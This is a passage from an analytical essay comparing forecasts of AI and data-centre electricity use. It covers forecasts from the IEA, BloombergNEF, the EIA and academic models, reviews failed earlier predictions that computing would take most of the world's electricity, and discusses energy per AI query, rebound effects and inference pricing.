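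Forecasts based on compute rise steeply after 2027. According to Europe 2031, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, estimated in 2025 that AI would need 435 GW by 2030. Europe 2031 itself forecasts a lower figure, 370 GW by 2031, because a shortage of the machines that print advanced chips would slow the growth of compute from 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold. At half load, AI alone would then use about 1,600 TWh a year, or 4.7% of the world's electricity. The IEA's Base Case projects only 226 GW for all data centres in 2030.

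These forecasts leave open whether developers can build and power enough data centres for all the chips. BloombergNEF tested this by comparing its list of projects with a forecast of AI chip sales. The chips would require 207 GW of US capacity by 2033, but BloombergNEF expects developers to build 63 GW less because of energy constraints. The real shortfall would be larger, since the 207 GW excludes ordinary servers. Some of the chips might go to other countries or replace older ones sooner than planned, and customers might buy fewer of them.

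### Why the IEA held its forecast and BloombergNEF did not

BloombergNEF's forecast of US data-centre capacity in 2035 rose about 2.5-fold in 15 months, from 78 GW (Kou and Limandibhratha, *Power for AI*) to 194 GW in July 2026. It was 106 GW in December 2025 (Axios, *The data center boom upwardly revised*, 2025), then rose 83% in about seven months. By contrast, the IEA's forecast for 2030 barely changed between April 2025 and April 2026, and the agency was still presenting the same outlook in June 2026 (Kauf, *Powering the Digital Economy*, 2026).

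The two revisions concern different years, which makes the contrast between them look larger than it is. BloombergNEF raised its US forecast for 2030 by 52%, from about 78 GW to 118 GW. The IEA's forecast for that year was already 100 GW. If both organisations define capacity in the same way, BloombergNEF moved from 22% below the IEA to 18% above it, so part of its revision only closed the gap between them.

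The forecasters also treat new project announcements differently. BloombergNEF attributes its revision mainly to its project list, which has grown by 101 GW since December. It raised its 2035 forecast by almost as much, 88 GW. Either it expects developers to finish nearly all of the additional projects, or it has become more optimistic about older ones, perhaps because construction is getting faster. The IEA also cites the boom in projects and investment as a reason to expect higher electricity use, but weighs it against shortages of equipment and grid connections and investors' growing doubts about returns. Because the IEA's model is based on shipments, its forecast does not rise automatically when developers announce more sites.

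The IEA expects chip production to limit growth in the next few years. Analysts estimate that the supply of high-speed memory can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027, roughly the amount in the IEA's Base Case. BloombergNEF considers electricity the tighter limit in the US, but expects developers to get around part of it. It estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data-centre demand in one year. The IEA's path from 52 GW in 2025 to 100 GW in 2030 requires adding just under 10 GW a year, and BloombergNEF's path to 194 GW requires almost 15 GW a year. Unless the grid connects data centres faster, BloombergNEF's forecast depends on 48 GW of on-site gas-fired power.

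Utilisation also affects the comparison. The IEA assumes that US data centres will draw an average of 49% of their installed capacity in 2030. At that rate, BloombergNEF's 118 GW would use about 510 TWh, or 9% of Smith and colleagues' figure for total US demand. For the share to reach BloombergNEF's 12%, average utilisation would have to be 64%, or total US demand would have to be lower. At utilisation of 49% to 64%, 194 GW in 2035 would use between 830 and 1,090 TWh.

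Data-centre consumption grew in 2025 by about as much as the IEA had projected. But for the IEA's Base Case to hold, growth at AI-focused sites would have to slow from 50% in 2025 to an average of about 25% a year.

The IEA's figure of 426 TWh for the United States now looks low. It is below Smith and colleagues' lowest figure, 521 TWh, and near the bottom of the Electric Power Research Institute's range of roughly 390–800 TWh. Other forecasters also expect more growth than they did before. Carter, King and colleagues (2026), in *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers*, examined a future in which US data-centre demand grows 30% faster until 2030 than they had previously assumed. Forecasts of US capacity in 2030 now differ by about 100 GW, and S&P's is above 180 GW, according to Utility Dive.

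### How much of the growth is inference

None of these forecasts has a separate total for inference, but Smith and colleagues provide enough detail to estimate one for the US. They expect AI servers to use 55% of data-centre electricity in 2030, and inference to use about 80% of that share. That comes to roughly 290 TWh, or 5% of US electricity, excluding cooling.

The IEA separates AI-focused data centres from the rest but does not divide their electricity use between training and inference. In its Base Case, AI-focused data centres use 465 TWh in 2030, or 1.4% of the world's electricity. If inference accounts for between 50% and 80% of that, it would use 0.7–1.1% of the world's electricity, two to three times its share in 2025.

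BloombergNEF expects AI training and inference together to make up more than half of US data-centre capacity. If AI used half of the data-centre electricity that BloombergNEF forecasts worldwide for 2035, and inference again took 50–80% of AI's share, inference would use about 2–3% of the world's electricity.

Dean divides computing by purpose only for the leading AI company. In this forecast, serving customers takes about 20% of the company's compute by 2027, far below the 80% that Smith and colleagues assume for inference across all US AI servers in 2030. Producing artificial training data takes another 20%, and running AI systems that do research takes 5–10%. These two uses also consist of running trained models, so the company's inference share could be from 20% to 50%, depending on whether an analyst counts work towards the next model.

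## Earlier forecasts that computing would take most electricity

The forecasts described so far give data centres at most 20% of US electricity. Predictions of half or more predate chatbots. In 1999 two American writers expected the internet to use half of US electricity within a decade. In 2015 two researchers at Huawei published a worst case in which communication technology would use 51% of the world's electricity in 2030. The same year, the US semiconductor industry projected that by 2040 computing would need more energy than the world produces. The first forecast was completely wrong, and actual use is far below the path projected by the other two. Sceptics now cite this record against forecasts about AI, but its relevance depends on why each forecast went wrong.

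### The internet and half of the US grid

Peter Huber, a columnist at *Forbes*, and Mark Mills, a consultant, published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" in May 1999. Mills and Lovins's *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999) contains the full article and the objections it provoked. Huber and Mills estimated that a typical personal computer and its accessories drew 1,000 watts, and added two or three pieces of network equipment for each device on a desk. They calculated that at least 100 million devices on the internet used 290 TWh a year, or 8% of US demand. Including computers that were not online, and the electricity used to make them, brought the total to 13%. They thought it "reasonable to project" that the digital economy would use half of the grid's electricity within a decade.

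Their starting figure was wrong. Scientists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, writing with a federal official and an industry representative, replied that a computer and monitor drew about 150 watts. In an office, a computer, monitor and printer averaged 60 watts over the year, because people switched them off or let them sleep. *Rebuttal to Testimony on ‘Kyoto and the Internet’* (Koomey, 2000) reported that realistic inputs cut the estimate of the internet's electricity use by a factor of eight, which would put it at about 1% of the US total. All office, telecommunications and network equipment used about 3%, including the electricity needed to manufacture it.

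Mills answered that his model agreed with official data. The model estimated that computers used 6% of US electricity in 1995, and a federal survey had found that computers in commercial buildings alone used 4%. But a rise from 6% to 13% by 1998 was hardly possible. US electricity sales were growing by 2.1% a year, and computers would have had to account for nearly all of that growth, even after allowing for manufacturing, which is counted in the 13% but not in the 6%.

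Huber and Mills gave no calculation to show how computing's share would rise from 13% to 50%. If all other uses had stayed flat, total US electricity consumption would have had to grow by 5.7% a year for ten years. Koomey pointed out that growth in consumption had slowed since 1995, from 2.6% a year in the previous decade, while the economy grew faster. A presentation for NASEO (2026), the association of US state energy officials, compares the 1999 forecast with data centres' share of US electricity in 2010, which was about 2%. Desktop computers used additional electricity, but far less than the other 48% needed to match the forecast.

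### Computing and the world's energy

The 2040 projection comes from an appendix to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Rebooting the IT Revolution* (2015), which the association wrote with the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry research group. They extrapolated the growth of the world's computing capacity and estimated how many times its chips would switch a bit between 0 and 1 in a year. Then they multiplied:

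energy for computing = number of bit transitions × energy per transition.

The forecast held the energy per transition at 10⁻¹⁴ joules, about the best that mainstream systems achieved at the time. On that assumption, computing would need more energy than the world produces by 2040.

The calculation fails because it assumes that computing grows exponentially for 25 years while hardware efficiency stays fixed. The error is larger because the number of transitions comes from a formula fitted to 39 chips made between 1971 and 2011. In that formula, a chip that runs ten times as many instructions per second needs 36 times as many transitions. With fixed energy per transition, each instruction on the faster chip would take 3.6 times as much energy, but in practice new chips have used less energy per instruction.

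The industry groups knew that efficiency could improve. Their chart includes a target of 10⁻¹⁷ joules, at which the same computing would need a thousandth of the energy, and they used the projection to argue for government research funding. Headlines such as Power Magazine's *Computers May Need More Power than the World Can Generate by 2040* left out the condition that efficiency would not improve.

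The Semiconductor Research Corporation's *Interim Report for the Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* (2020) repeated the warning more cautiously. It allows for better devices, but still projects that the energy used by general-purpose computing will double about every three years while world energy production rises by 2% a year. It also includes a scenario in which market forces stop the growth in computing before energy runs out. Slides for the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* (2021) still show computing's energy needs exceeding world energy production, but state that growth "may be not sustainable" by 2040, where the 2015 report had "will not be sustainable".

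The date is still 14 years away, but growth would have to speed up extraordinarily for the projection to come true. Data centres used about 0.3% of the world's energy in 2025. To overtake world production by 2040, their use would have to outgrow it by nearly 50% a year for 15 years. If all other computers together used as much again, the required rate would still be 40%. A similar claim about 2030 already looks impossible. SLAC (2024), a US national laboratory, repeats the three-year doubling in a media kit and concludes that semiconductors could use nearly 20% of the world's energy production by 2030. At that rate of doubling, they would have used about 7% in 2025, more than 20 times as much as all data centres.

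### Communication technology to 2030

Andrae and Edler (2015), in *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*, covered televisions, phones, computers, networks and data centres, along with the electricity used to make them. Their worst case of 51% is for all of these together, and their best case is 8%. For data centres, they started with electricity use in 2010 and moved forward one year at a time:

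next year's electricity = this year's electricity × growth factor of data traffic × (1 − efficiency gain).

Traffic starts at 1,400 exabytes in 2010 (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The efficiency gain is the yearly fall in electricity used per unit of traffic. It differs between the cases until 2021. From 2022 it is 5% a year in all of them, because Andrae and Edler expected chips to improve more slowly. The electricity figures below follow from their inputs.

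| Case | Traffic in 2030 | Yearly efficiency gain to 2021 | Data centres in 2030 | Share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 80,000 exabytes | 15% | 1,140 TWh | 3% |
| Expected | 107,000 exabytes | 10% | 2,960 TWh | 7.5% |
| Worst | 156,000 exabytes | 5% | 7,940 TWh | 13% |

Traffic in the worst case is at most twice that in the best case, but electricity use is seven times as high, so most of the difference comes from the assumed efficiency gains. These have an even greater effect for mobile networks, where they range from 10% to 30% a year. Mobile networks use 34 TWh of electricity in 2030 in the best case and 2,800 TWh in the worst.

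Andrae and Edler thought costs would probably prevent the worst case, and that the outcome would fall between the best and expected cases. Other people quoted the high figures without these qualifications. In 2021 it was still common to read that data centres and communications could use 8% or even 20% of the world's electricity by 2030. Andrae considers those figures too high and has since lowered his predictions, according to Data Center Dynamics.

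The best case, in which data centres use 3% of electricity in 2030, matches the IEA's current projection. The expected and worst cases were too high because they estimated growth in energy use from growth in traffic and allowed too little for efficiency gains. The network forecasts have the same error. *Electricity intensity of internet data transmission* (2017) found that the electricity needed to send a given amount of data had halved about every two years since 2000 in developed countries. This is a fall of about 29% a year, whereas Andrae and Edler assumed improvements of 5–15% a year for fixed networks.

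### Six times the computing for 6% more electricity

Masanet, Shehabi, Lei, Smith and Koomey published the main correction in *Science* in February 2020. They worked from counts of equipment, as Smith and colleagues do for the US, instead of scaling up an old total. *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (Koomey, 2020) reports that electricity use rose by 6%, from 194 TWh in 2010 to 205 TWh in 2018. Over the same period, the number of compute instances (virtual computers, several of which can share a server) grew 6.5-fold, traffic 11-fold and storage capacity 26-fold. Electricity use per compute instance therefore fell by about 20% a year.

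Whether data centres' electricity use plateaued depends on which estimates are right. *How much energy do data centers use?* cites an estimate of 196 TWh for 2020 from Masanet's group and one of 400 TWh from Hintemann, another researcher whose models it treats as credible. The IEA's later figures fit the lower estimate better, since its growth rates imply that data centres used about 235 TWh in 2019.

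The table uses these results to rework Andrae and Edler's expected case. Their estimate was too high because electricity per unit of traffic fell by 25% a year, not the 10% they assumed. Traffic itself grew faster than they expected, rising 11-fold by 2018, while their average growth rate of 24% a year would have produced less than a sixfold rise. The second row starts from the actual figure of 205 TWh in 2018 and then applies their assumptions. The third row starts from the same figure but has electricity per unit of traffic continue to fall by 25% a year. Both rows keep traffic growing at 24% a year.

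| Version of the expected case | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,300 TWh | 2,960 TWh |
| Real use in 2018, then the original efficiency gains | 560 TWh | 1,270 TWh |
| Real use in 2018, then gains of 25% a year | 120 TWh | 80 TWh |
| IEA estimate and Base Case | 485 TWh | 945 TWh |

Correcting the first eight years removes more than half of the original forecast for 2030. But assuming that the efficiency gains of the 2010s would continue gives 120 TWh for 2025, a quarter of what data centres used. That is a larger proportional error than in Andrae and Edler's original forecast, which was 2.7 times too high. The second row comes within about 15% of the 2025 figure. Some of that accuracy is luck, because a model can compute for a long time to produce a short text answer, so traffic is a poor guide to such work.

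### Savings that happen only once

Masanet and Lei (2020), in *How much energy do data centers really use?*, attribute the plateau to three changes. Servers and storage drives became more efficient. Operators adopted virtualisation, software that lets one server run many applications that used to need separate machines. Companies moved work from their own server rooms to very large data centres with much better cooling.

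Koomey's figures show that nearly all of the saving came from putting more work on each server. The average number of servers per workload fell by a factor of five, so the world needed only 30% more servers to run 6.5 times as many compute instances. Electricity use per server, including its share of cooling and storage, fell by only about a fifth. Better cooling is enough to explain that drop, because the ratio of a data centre's total electricity use to that of its computing equipment fell by 25%.

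That change came partly from virtualisation, which puts idle server capacity to use and so yields a one-time saving, and partly from better chips, which let each server run more applications. The energy servers needed for a given amount of computing fell by a factor of four, and this kind of improvement can continue. The data do not separate the two effects, so the claim that the savings of the 2010s were a one-time gain is only partly right.

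Operators have less left to save on cooling. US data centres that house AI equipment already use only about 14.5% more electricity than the equipment itself, so even perfect cooling and power supply would cut their consumption by 13%. Reducing idle time could save more. The example server from earlier averages 3 kW at 20% load, the load Berkeley Lab assumes for inference in 2030, and 6 kW at 80% load. At the higher load it does four times the work on twice the power, which halves the energy per answer. Operators could achieve only part of this saving, since they need spare servers for busy hours.

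Masanet and his co-authors calculated that the remaining efficiency measures could keep electricity use roughly flat through only one more doubling of computing after 2018. Compute instances had been doubling every three years, a pace that would have exhausted those measures around 2021. Masanet and Lei also warned of a significant risk that demand, particularly from AI, would grow faster than efficiency during the 2020s.

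### Whether the old failures count against AI forecasts

Amory Lovins, who disputed the 1999 forecast when it appeared, thinks the same thing is happening again. In a paper hosted by Stanford (2025), he argues that belief in the forecast led companies to build hundreds of unneeded power plants, at a cost to investors, and that expectations for AI have likewise run ahead of actual demand. US grid electricity fell in 2023 and rose by only 2% in 2024. (Lovins gives the deadline of the old forecast as 2020, which is more generous than the decade Huber and Mills allowed.)

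Like the 1,000-watt figure for a computer, widely cited estimates of the energy AI uses to answer a question appear to have been too high. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) estimate that a typical question to a large model takes 0.31 watt-hours. They found that the widely cited estimates were 4 to 20 times too high, mainly because they left out standard ways of saving energy, such as processing many users' questions together. Improvements already in sight could cut the energy per question by a further factor of 8 to 20.

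But Oviedo and colleagues also show that changes in use can cancel such efficiency gains. Questions that lead a model to write about 15 times as much text take 13 times as much energy. A service would use 0.7 gigawatt-hours a day to answer a billion ordinary questions. If a tenth of the questions needed these longer answers, it would use 1.7 gigawatt-hours, and the expected efficiency improvements would reduce that only to 0.8.

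The main forecasts start from shipments of servers and chips, the approach that exposed the mistakes of 1999 and 2015. They do not multiply the energy per question by the number of questions, so errors in that figure matter less than the error about personal computers did. Analysts can still get shipments or utilisation wrong, but an eightfold error in the starting figure is much less likely.

The other reading is that the growth has already begun. In 2000 Koomey could point out that growth in electricity demand had slowed while the internet boomed, but the same test gives a different result today. Berkeley Lab's estimates imply that US data centres added about 42 TWh of demand in 2025, enough on its own to raise the country's electricity use by 1%. Worldwide, data centres' electricity use grew 17% in 2025, according to the IEA. In *New perspectives on internet electricity use in 2030*, Andrae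 makes the related objection that studies assume past power use can predict the next decade's and that chips can keep improving as before.

This second reading is stronger for forecasts to 2030. A share of about 3% implies slower growth than in 2025, and forecasters can reach that figure without making any of the three old mistakes. The record also includes forecasts that were too low, such as BloombergNEF's forecast of US capacity at the end of 2025 and Dean's forecast of AI's power needs.

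The failures of old forecasts are better evidence against claims that computing will take half or more of all electricity, because those claims still depend on extending a growth rate for decades. The earlier calculation that data centres would reach 50% in 2056, for example, assumed growth of 17% a year. Data-centre electricity use grew by less than 1% a year between 2010 and 2018, and the growth rate has since risen more than tenfold, so neither rate is a safe basis for forecasting the decade after it.

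## How efficiency and demand combine to 2050

Most projections for 2050 put data centres at between 5% and 10% of the world's electricity. Server shipments cannot support a forecast that far ahead, so forecasters make assumptions about two opposing trends: people want more computing, and each unit of computing takes less electricity. Both enter a simple identity:

electricity = amount of service × energy per unit of service.

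If the service doubles and the energy per unit halves, electricity use stays the same.

### What determines the energy per task

For AI, the identity has four parts:

electricity = number of tasks × computation per task × energy per computation × overhead.

Energy per computation depends on the chips. The performance per watt of the best AI chips has improved by roughly 30–40% a year over the past decade, according to the IEA, although the gains are gradually slowing. Power usage effectiveness, described earlier, measures overhead. Cutting it from 1.6 to 1.2 would save a quarter of a site's electricity, but operators find it hard to change after construction.

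Computation per task depends on the algorithms and the length of the task. The IEA cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. If that rate applied to inference, better algorithms and chips together would cut the energy for a fixed task about 3.8-fold a year. The IEA finds that this energy has recently fallen faster, by at least tenfold a year. Google reported a 33-fold fall in the energy for its median text prompt over the 12 months to May 2025. Better ways of running models, such as calculating with less precise numbers, probably account for much of the difference.

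Electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, despite a tenfold fall in energy per task. If that fall applied to everything the data centres did, the number of tasks of constant difficulty must have grown about 15-fold. The major model providers reported three times as many active users, so each user would account for five times as much work. The real increase in work was probably smaller, because training and older kinds of AI are unlikely to have become more efficient as fast as chatbots did.

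Longer tasks are one reason for the growth. The IEA estimates that GPUs use about 0.05 watt-hours (Wh) to produce a short text reply from one medium-sized model, and about 50 Wh when the same model works as an agent, planning and carrying out a task in several steps and reasoning at length at each one. The thousandfold difference is only indicative, because the IEA calculated the agent figure from the amount of text such a task produces. At a billion of these agent tasks a day, the GPUs alone would use about 18 TWh a year, equal to 12% of the electricity that AI-focused data centres used in 2025. Agents can also run while nobody is waiting for an answer, so the hours people spend at a screen do not limit their use.

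### A billion questions a day

Oviedo and colleagues' estimate for a typical question, 0.31 Wh, comes from a short formula:

energy per answer = overhead ratio × server power × length of answer ÷ writing speed.

An answer's length is measured in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. Suppose a server with eight H100 chips draws 7.1 kW, the overhead ratio is 1.2, and the server writes 2,300 tokens a second for all its users combined. An answer of 300 tokens then takes 0.31 Wh. If the server handled fewer users at once, it would write fewer tokens a second while drawing nearly as much power, so each answer would take more energy.

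Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion such questions a day use 0.73 GWh, an average of 0.73 Wh each. This is more than twice the median because a minority of answers are very long, and because the total includes 31% extra for networking, spare servers and uneven demand during the day. If a tenth of the questions need long answers, typically of 5,000 tokens, they estimate a daily total of 1.7 GWh, which implies about 10.4 Wh for each long answer. The table extends this result to other shares of long answers. Its third column includes modest efficiency gains, which roughly halve the energy per answer.

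| Share of questions with long answers | Electricity per day | With efficiency gains | Long answers' share of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.73 GWh | 0.33 GWh | 0% |
| 10% | 1.7 GWh | 0.8 GWh | 61% |
| 25% | 3.2 GWh | 1.5 GWh | 83% |
| 50% | 5.6 GWh | 2.6 GWh | 93% |
| 100% | 10.4 GWh | 4.9 GWh | 100% |

Oviedo and colleagues assumed that 10% of questions would need long answers because those answers would then contain about half of all tokens, in line with published data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. The modest gains would disappear once about 9% of questions needed long answers. Oviedo and colleagues get an eightfold gain by multiplying 1.5 for hardware, 2 for running the models better and about 2.5 for better models, and a twentyfold gain by using 2, 2.5 and 4 respectively. Long answers would cancel the eightfold gain if they made up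 53% of all answers. They could not cancel the twentyfold gain even if every answer were long, but a twentyfold increase in the number of questions could.

The calculation leaves out images and video, and it understates the energy needed for tasks that involve reading very long documents. These limitations matter more as people move from asking models questions to assigning them work.

Users can also save energy by choosing smaller models. In *Small is Sufficient*, da Silva Barros, Giroire and colleagues (2025) compared models for common tasks such as translation and speech recognition. In speech recognition, the best model was 14 times larger than an efficient alternative but performed only 7.8% better. They estimate that choosing efficient models everywhere would cut AI's energy use by 27.8%, while always choosing the best-performing ones would raise it by 111%. The cut would be a one-time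 saving, and 50% annual growth in energy use would cancel it in about ten months. The IEA also expects competition to push companies towards more capable models than most tasks need.

### When efficiency raises total use

The rebound effect is extra use caused by a gain in efficiency. It cancels some or all of the saving. If the extra use is larger than the saving, total consumption rises, which economists call the Jevons paradox.

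Suppose a better algorithm halves the computation for each answer and the price falls by half. The result depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. For a gain of factor k and an elasticity of ε,

change in electricity use = k^(ε − 1).

Electricity use rises only if the elasticity is above 1. With an elasticity of 0.7, people ask for 62% more answers and electricity use falls by 19%, instead of the 50% it would have fallen without a rebound. With an elasticity of 1.5, they ask for 183% more answers and electricity use rises by 41%.

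The formula assumes that the price falls in proportion to the energy saved, which is roughly right for algorithms but wrong for a chip that only uses less electricity. For the earlier chip that rents for $2 an hour, electricity is about 6% of the rent, so halving the chip's power would lower the price of computing by only 3%. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, use would rise by less than 5%, and total electricity use would fall by 48%. New chips usually do more work per dollar as well as per watt, so their rebound lies between these two cases.

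Rebound works differently while chips are scarce. If operators install every AI chip that factories can make, a better algorithm lets those chips process more queries, but their electricity use hardly changes. Greater efficiency lowers electricity use only if customers run out of uses for the extra computing and operators buy fewer chips.

Some growth in AI use is not rebound, because many people would have started using AI even if its price had not fallen, and better models make new kinds of work possible. Oviedo and colleagues acknowledge the rebound effect but do not estimate it, so they calculate the electricity needed for a given amount of use without predicting how much use there will be.

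### An energy model with an AI sector

Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, let the amount of use respond to income and prices. They added AI computing to the Global Change Analysis Model, an established model that calculates the prices at which energy supply matches demand, and ran it for the United States to 2050. Their equation is the same identity:

E(t) = S(t) × γ(t),

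where E is electricity, S is AI computing in FLOP and γ is the energy per FLOP, including cooling and other overheads. The model calculates S from economic growth, prices and two elasticities. In the baseline, a 1% rise in income raises demand for AI computing by 2.5%, and a 1% rise in price lowers it by 0.7%.

The baseline also keeps γ fixed, so efficiency never improves. In this scenario, AI data centres use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, roughly 10% of US electricity. Two other scenarios allow for efficiency gains. In the Rapid scenario, computing performance doubles every 2.34 years until 2035. In the Slow scenario, it rises by about 180% a decade, or 11% a year. Both result in lower electricity use than the baseline. Kim and colleagues call the Rapid result implausibly low and treat it only as a stress test.

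Kim and colleagues also varied the elasticities while keeping efficiency fixed. Price elasticities from −0.2 to −1.2 changed electricity use by no more than 5%. Raising the income elasticity from 2.5 to 3.5 increased electricity use in 2050 by about 150%. Use would then be about 2,080 TWh, or 22% of US electricity if the model's other electricity use stayed the same. They conclude that income matters far more than price, and that taxes or higher electricity prices alone would do little to limit demand.

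The Rapid scenario shows the model's main weakness. The scenario's efficiency gain of 34% a year is close to what AI chips have achieved. Over ten years, that 19-fold improvement would cut the baseline's 830 TWh to about 44 TWh. Real electricity use has grown quickly despite gains of this size because computing has grown even faster. In the baseline, computing grows by only 3.5% a year between 2030 and 2050, whereas the world's AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. The baseline leaves out efficiency gains and greatly underestimates the growth in computing, and its totals are reasonable because these two errors partly cancel.

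Measuring service in FLOP causes a related problem. Better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed for an answer and longer tasks increase them, but γ captures neither change. Both have to appear in S, but the model ties S to income and price, so the scenarios omit the two fastest changes in AI's energy use. Kim and colleagues also doubled their initial estimate of γ to match observed electricity use, so the model's FLOP are better read as an index than as a count of operations.

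The weak response to price is largely an assumption. Kim and colleagues took their price elasticities from studies of internet services and bitcoin. The price of computing also barely moves in the sensitivity test. Changing the elasticity by 0.5 shifts demand by 5%, which implies a price change of only about 10%. If the price instead fell tenfold, demand would rise 1.6-fold with an elasticity of −0.2 and 16-fold with one of −1.2.

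The income result also needs caution. The studies that Kim and colleagues cite for comparable services support income elasticities of 1.6–2.0, so even the baseline's 2.5 is high, and 3.5 is far above the range. But no elasticity of this kind describes the recent growth in AI use, which has grown much faster than income. People are adopting a new technology, which can happen quickly even if incomes stay flat.

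The 10% share implies that the United States will use about 8,300 TWh of electricity in 2050, which is unusually high. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) expects national consumption to grow by 0.9–1.6% a year, according to the American Public Power Association. At those rates, consumption would rise from about 4,200 TWh in 2025 to between 5,250 and 6,250 TWh in 2050, and 830 TWh would be 13–16% of the total.

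Newer forecasts reach the baseline's 2050 levels much earlier. The baseline should be compared with forecasts for all data centres, because Kim and colleagues' 420 TWh for AI in 2030 is almost the same as the IEA's figure for all US data centres. Smith and colleagues expect data centres to use 11.8% of US electricity in 2030. In the Electric Power Research Institute's high scenario, computing equipment alone uses 612 TWh that year, according to *Estimating data center water use* (2026). BloombergNEF's forecast for 2035 implies at least 830 TWh, which the baseline doesn't reach until 2050.

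Kim and colleagues find that in the Rapid scenario, demand outweighs efficiency before 2035 only if the income elasticity is very high, but electricity use can rise quickly once the efficiency gains stop. In the Slow scenario, demand outweighs efficiency at more moderate elasticities. The number of years chips keep improving can therefore matter as much as the yearly rate of improvement.

### Other projections for 2050

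The EIA also makes projections to 2050, but counts servers rather than FLOP. *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026) projects that US servers will use between 446 and 818 TWh in 2050, excluding cooling. In the high case, according to Utility Dive, the number of AI servers grows exponentially until 2050, with no efficiency gains beyond historical trends. In the EIA's baseline, the average power draw of servers falls by an extra 10% every three years after 2040, which by itself lowers their electricity use in 2050 by 30%. The bottom of the range already looks too low, because Smith and colleagues' forecast implies that US computing equipment will use about 480 TWh in 2030, more than the EIA's lowest figure for servers in 2050.

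*Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways* (Fan, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) estimates how global data-centre electricity use has changed with countries' digital development, as measured by a United Nations index of online government services, telecommunications and education. Between 2010 and 2017, a 1% rise in the index was associated with a 0.5% fall in data-centre electricity use, because efficiency gains outweighed growth in demand. Between 2020 and 2024, a 1% rise was associated with a 7.5% increase. Fan and colleagues applied these two relationships to the IEA's figures for 2030 to project low and high paths for five standard scenarios of population and economic growth.

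In the middle scenario, data centres use about 2,500 TWh in 2050, or 5% of the world's electricity, with a range of 770–4,300 TWh. In North America and Europe, the choice between the two historical periods changes the result more than the choice of economic scenario does. This supports the view that economic growth alone is not enough to forecast data-centre electricity use. However, the index is a rough guide to AI, and its growth must slow as countries approach its maximum value of 1.

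| Projection for 2050 | Area | Electricity | Share of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enerdata | World | 2,300 TWh | 4.6% (calculated) |
| Fan and colleagues, middle scenario | World | 2,500 TWh | 5% |
| BloombergNEF, 2025 | World | 3,700 TWh | 8.7% |
| BloombergNEF, May 2026 | World | about 4,400 TWh (calculated) | 10% |
| Shell, Surge scenario | World | about 5,000 TWh | 10% (calculated) |
| Kim and colleagues, baseline | US | 830 TWh | 10% |
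| EIA, servers only | US | 446–818 TWh | 8–13% (calculated) |

The calculated world shares are fractions of 50,000 TWh, the total that Fan and colleagues take from the IEA. Enerdata, a research company, bases its projection on a scenario in which countries keep their climate pledges. Shell's figure, which Fan and colleagues cite, is for AI and related computing infrastructure. The low end of the EIA's US range is its lower figure divided by the lower national total, and the high end is its higher figure divided by the higher total.

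BloombergNEF's 2025 outlook put data centres at 8.7% of electricity demand in 2050, below electric vehicles at 11.2%, according to Latitude Media's *Will data center demand extend the life of fossil fuel plants*. Rinnovabili gives the data centre figure as 3,700 TWh. The press release for the 2026 outlook gives two conflicting figures for data centres in 2050, a tenth of the world's electricity and 1,114 TWh, or 3.6% (BloombergNEF, 2026). The smaller figure is probably for a year around 2030, because 1,114 TWh and 3.6% together imply world demand only 18% above its 2025 level, whereas the outlook has demand rising 29% by 2035 and 69% by 2050. A tenth of demand in 2050 would be about 4,400 TWh.

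The long-range projections have not kept up with the shorter ones. BloombergNEF's forecast for 2035 rose from 1,200 TWh in its 2025 outlook to 2,354 TWh in November 2026. If the November forecast is right, data centres will use about as much electricity in 2035 as Enerdata, and Fan and colleagues in their middle scenario, project for 2050. Those two projections would then be right only if use barely grew between 2035 and 2050.

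In all the projections, growth slows sharply, and the result depends largely on when. *Powering the Future of AI* (2026) sets out 21 pathways for European data-centre capacity. In one, growth falls from 11% a year before 2030 to 10% until 2035, 5% until 2040 and 2.5% after that, so capacity grows 2.6-fold between 2030 and 2050. At a constant 10% a year, it would grow 6.7-fold. There is too little historical data to tell which path is more likely, because AI data centres have existed on a large scale for only a few years.

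The identity shows how much computing each share would allow. The next table starts from the IEA's figure of 945 TWh for 2030 and assumes that all other electricity use reaches 47,500 TWh in 2050 and that overhead stays constant. It compares chips that improve by 11% a year, as in Kim and colleagues' Slow scenario, with chips that keep improving by 35% a year.

| Data centres' share in 2050 | Growth in their electricity use | Growth in computing, slower chip progress | Growth in computing, faster chip progress |
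|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% a year | 21-fold (16% a year) | 1,070-fold (42% a year) |
| 10% | 9% a year | 44-fold (21% a year) | 2,260-fold (47% a year) |
| 50% | 22% a year | 390-fold (35% a year) | 20,300-fold (64% a year) |

A 5% share of electricity with fast chip progress allows more computing than a 50% share with slow progress. AI could therefore expand enormously while using a small share of electricity, especially since better algorithms would get more out of each computation. Even reaching the 50% share would require slower growth in computing than in 2025, but that growth would have to last for 20 years. At that share, data centres would use 47,500 TWh a year, about two-thirds more than the world consumed in 2025, and customers would have to find the extra computing valuable enough to pay for it.

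## How falling prices affect spending on inference

Enormous growth in the quantity of inference need not raise its share of the economy, because the price is falling almost as fast. Spending is price times quantity, so the share of GDP rises only if

growth factor of quantity ÷ factor by which the price falls > growth factor of GDP,

with GDP in current dollars. If the price falls 16-fold in a year and GDP grows by 5%, customers must buy 16.8 times as much inference just to keep its share constant.

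Korinek and McKelvey estimate that in the United States in 2025, the price of inference fell about 16-fold and the quantity grew about 39-fold, so spending grew about 2.4-fold. If the quantity had grown only 15-fold, inference's share of output would have fallen. The share has to be calculated at current prices, because at 2023 prices their AI GDP for 2025 would be $31 trillion, more than the entire GDP of the United States. At 2025 prices, it was $251 billion.

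### Why price indices disagree

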